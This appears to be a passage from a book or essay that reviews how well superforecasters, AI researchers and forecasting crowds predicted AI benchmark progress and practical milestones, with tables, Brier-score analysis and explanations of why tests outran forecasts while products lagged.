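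The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were far too pessimistic. They gave a 5% chance that the error rate would be below 45% in 2024, but it had fallen to 30.4% by June 2023. Many had probably not heard of Minerva, which came out around the time they answered. The superforecasters later revised their forecasts. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was a 20% error rate, with a 5% chance of a rate below 5%.

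The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

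The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes in the table, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. The superforecasters were more cautious than the specialists about both climate technology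 and AI, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. The rules would do much worse at predicting a jump like the one on MATH.

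### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of the 352 respondents. They gave the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The team repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents.

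The table shows the four tasks closest to the cases in earlier chapters. The dates come from Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress* (2023) and Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in those chapters.

| Task | 2016 survey: 10%, 50%, 90% | 2022 survey: 50% | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2019, 2023, 2031 | 2027 | Met for widely used languages |
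| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2021, 2026, 2036 | 2027 | Unclear |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2019, 2021, 2026 | 2026–27 | Met |
| The same, for open-ended questions | 2021, 2026, 2031 | 2027 | Probably met |

Levermore judged in February 2023 that machines did not yet translate as well as a fluent amateur. After a few quick tests of ChatGPT, Alexander was less sure. In the 2024 translation competition, machines beat commissioned professionals in several language pairs, a higher standard than the survey's. The median forecast made in 2016, which was 2023, was therefore about right, and the median forecast made in 2022 was probably at least three years too late.

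Transcription is harder to judge. Alexander first planned to count it as not achieved because machines were behind the best transcribers, but accepted Levermore's verdict that it had been achieved after a reminder that the word in the question was "typical". Even so, one of Alexander's tables dates the achievement to 2022 and two others leave it open. A reader who commented on Levermore's article tried OpenAI's Whisper on a noisy recording with varied accents and thought it did worse than a typical person would. Machines still did badly on the dinner-party recordings, but nobody seems to have measured how an ordinary listener would do on them.

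Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT could answer both kinds of factual question when it launched in November 2022. That was generous, since ChatGPT often invented its answers, but by 2025 models with web search answered nearly every SimpleQA question correctly. The researchers surveyed in 2022, only months before ChatGPT's launch, had expected AI to need another four or five years to answer both kinds of question.

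#### A good survey and a bad one

Levermore scored the forecasts in the 2016 survey with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers who responded to the survey scored 0.21. Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become possible, and the respondents' answers implied about nine. Multiplying their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

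That looks like good calibration, but it depends on a few borderline judgments. Levermore had marked good school essays as not achieved, but after seeing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, he thought it reasonable to count them as achieved. Doing so raises the score to 0.24, hardly better than giving everything a 50% chance.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than their median dates and none later. It had achieved some of them before the survey began. An AI system had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median respondent expected it would take until 2027 to build a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker.

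Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, whatever year they are asked. If the task takes seven years, people asked at the start will be close, but people asked six years later will still say five years when only one remains. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical date moved three years later. The date for factual questions moved by five and a half years, almost the full six, while the date for transcription moved by only one. Dates in the ASRU surveys of speech researchers had moved later in a similar way between 1997 and 2009. But a separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found that researchers had moved their dates for several near-term tasks earlier.

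#### The wording of the question

When respondents to the 2016 survey were asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, their median answer was ten years away. When respondents were asked for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%, rather than the 50% implied by the first answer. Levermore checked ten tasks for this effect. Asking for a probability made the forecast later for five of them, including transcription, and earlier for two. The median date of 2026 for transcription is therefore less precise than it looks.

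Questions about all human work show a much larger effect. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, which took place in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The date for tasks was now 2047, but the date for occupations was still as late as 2116. Respondents who had thought the matter through would be unlikely to put such similar events 69 years apart.

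### Why tests and products surprise people in opposite directions

One reason is that it takes only one successful team to set a test record, while a reliable product needs almost everything to work. Suppose ten teams are working on a test, and each independently has a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Suppose also that a robotaxi service depends on ten things, such as handling roadworks, getting permits and having enough remote staff, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten will be ready is 0.9^10, or 35%. Someone who considers each team or requirement separately will be too pessimistic about the test and too optimistic about the service.

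A test score also averages over many questions, so a system can do very well while failing on the strangest ones. A product's users may encounter those rare cases every day. Once a test is published, developers can work directly on raising their scores, as they did with translation metrics.

Part of the difference must come from who was forecasting, since Musk was selling cars and superforecasters gain nothing from hype. But the tournament suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because the same superforecasters were too pessimistic about how AI would do on tests and too optimistic about machines that somebody had to build, pay for and run. Similarly, within AI, the Metaculus crowd was well calibrated on MATH and MMLU in 2023 but later gave an 80% chance to a fivefold fall in hallucinations that didn't happen.

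The organisers' choice of tests probably contributed too. They picked MATH when the best system got 93% of the problems wrong, so results could beat expectations by far more than they could fall short. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

One counterexample is the test on altered pictures, a published test where forecasters expected too few errors. It is only a partial exception, because it measures how a system copes when somebody is trying to make it fail, which is closer to what a product has to handle.

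A survey of expectations for 2025 produced a clearer exception. It collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. One question concerned SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. The forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The error rate was therefore 19% rather than the expected 12%, even though the test was well known and every major developer was trying to score well on it. The respondents were about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and underestimated AI's performance on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

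The explanation therefore seems to work best for new tests with low scores. Once a system gets most questions right, the remaining ones tend to be harder, and some may be faulty, so progress can slow just when forecasters have learned to expect jumps. Forecasters may also have overcorrected after the surprises of 2022. Open Philanthropy cites a broader analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found only weak, inconclusive evidence of bias about the speed of progress.

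Forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its author made that January. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could finish half the time already looked too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, later thought this prediction had clearly failed, and then decided the case was more ambiguous. The 2016 survey was much further off on mathematics, with a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal.
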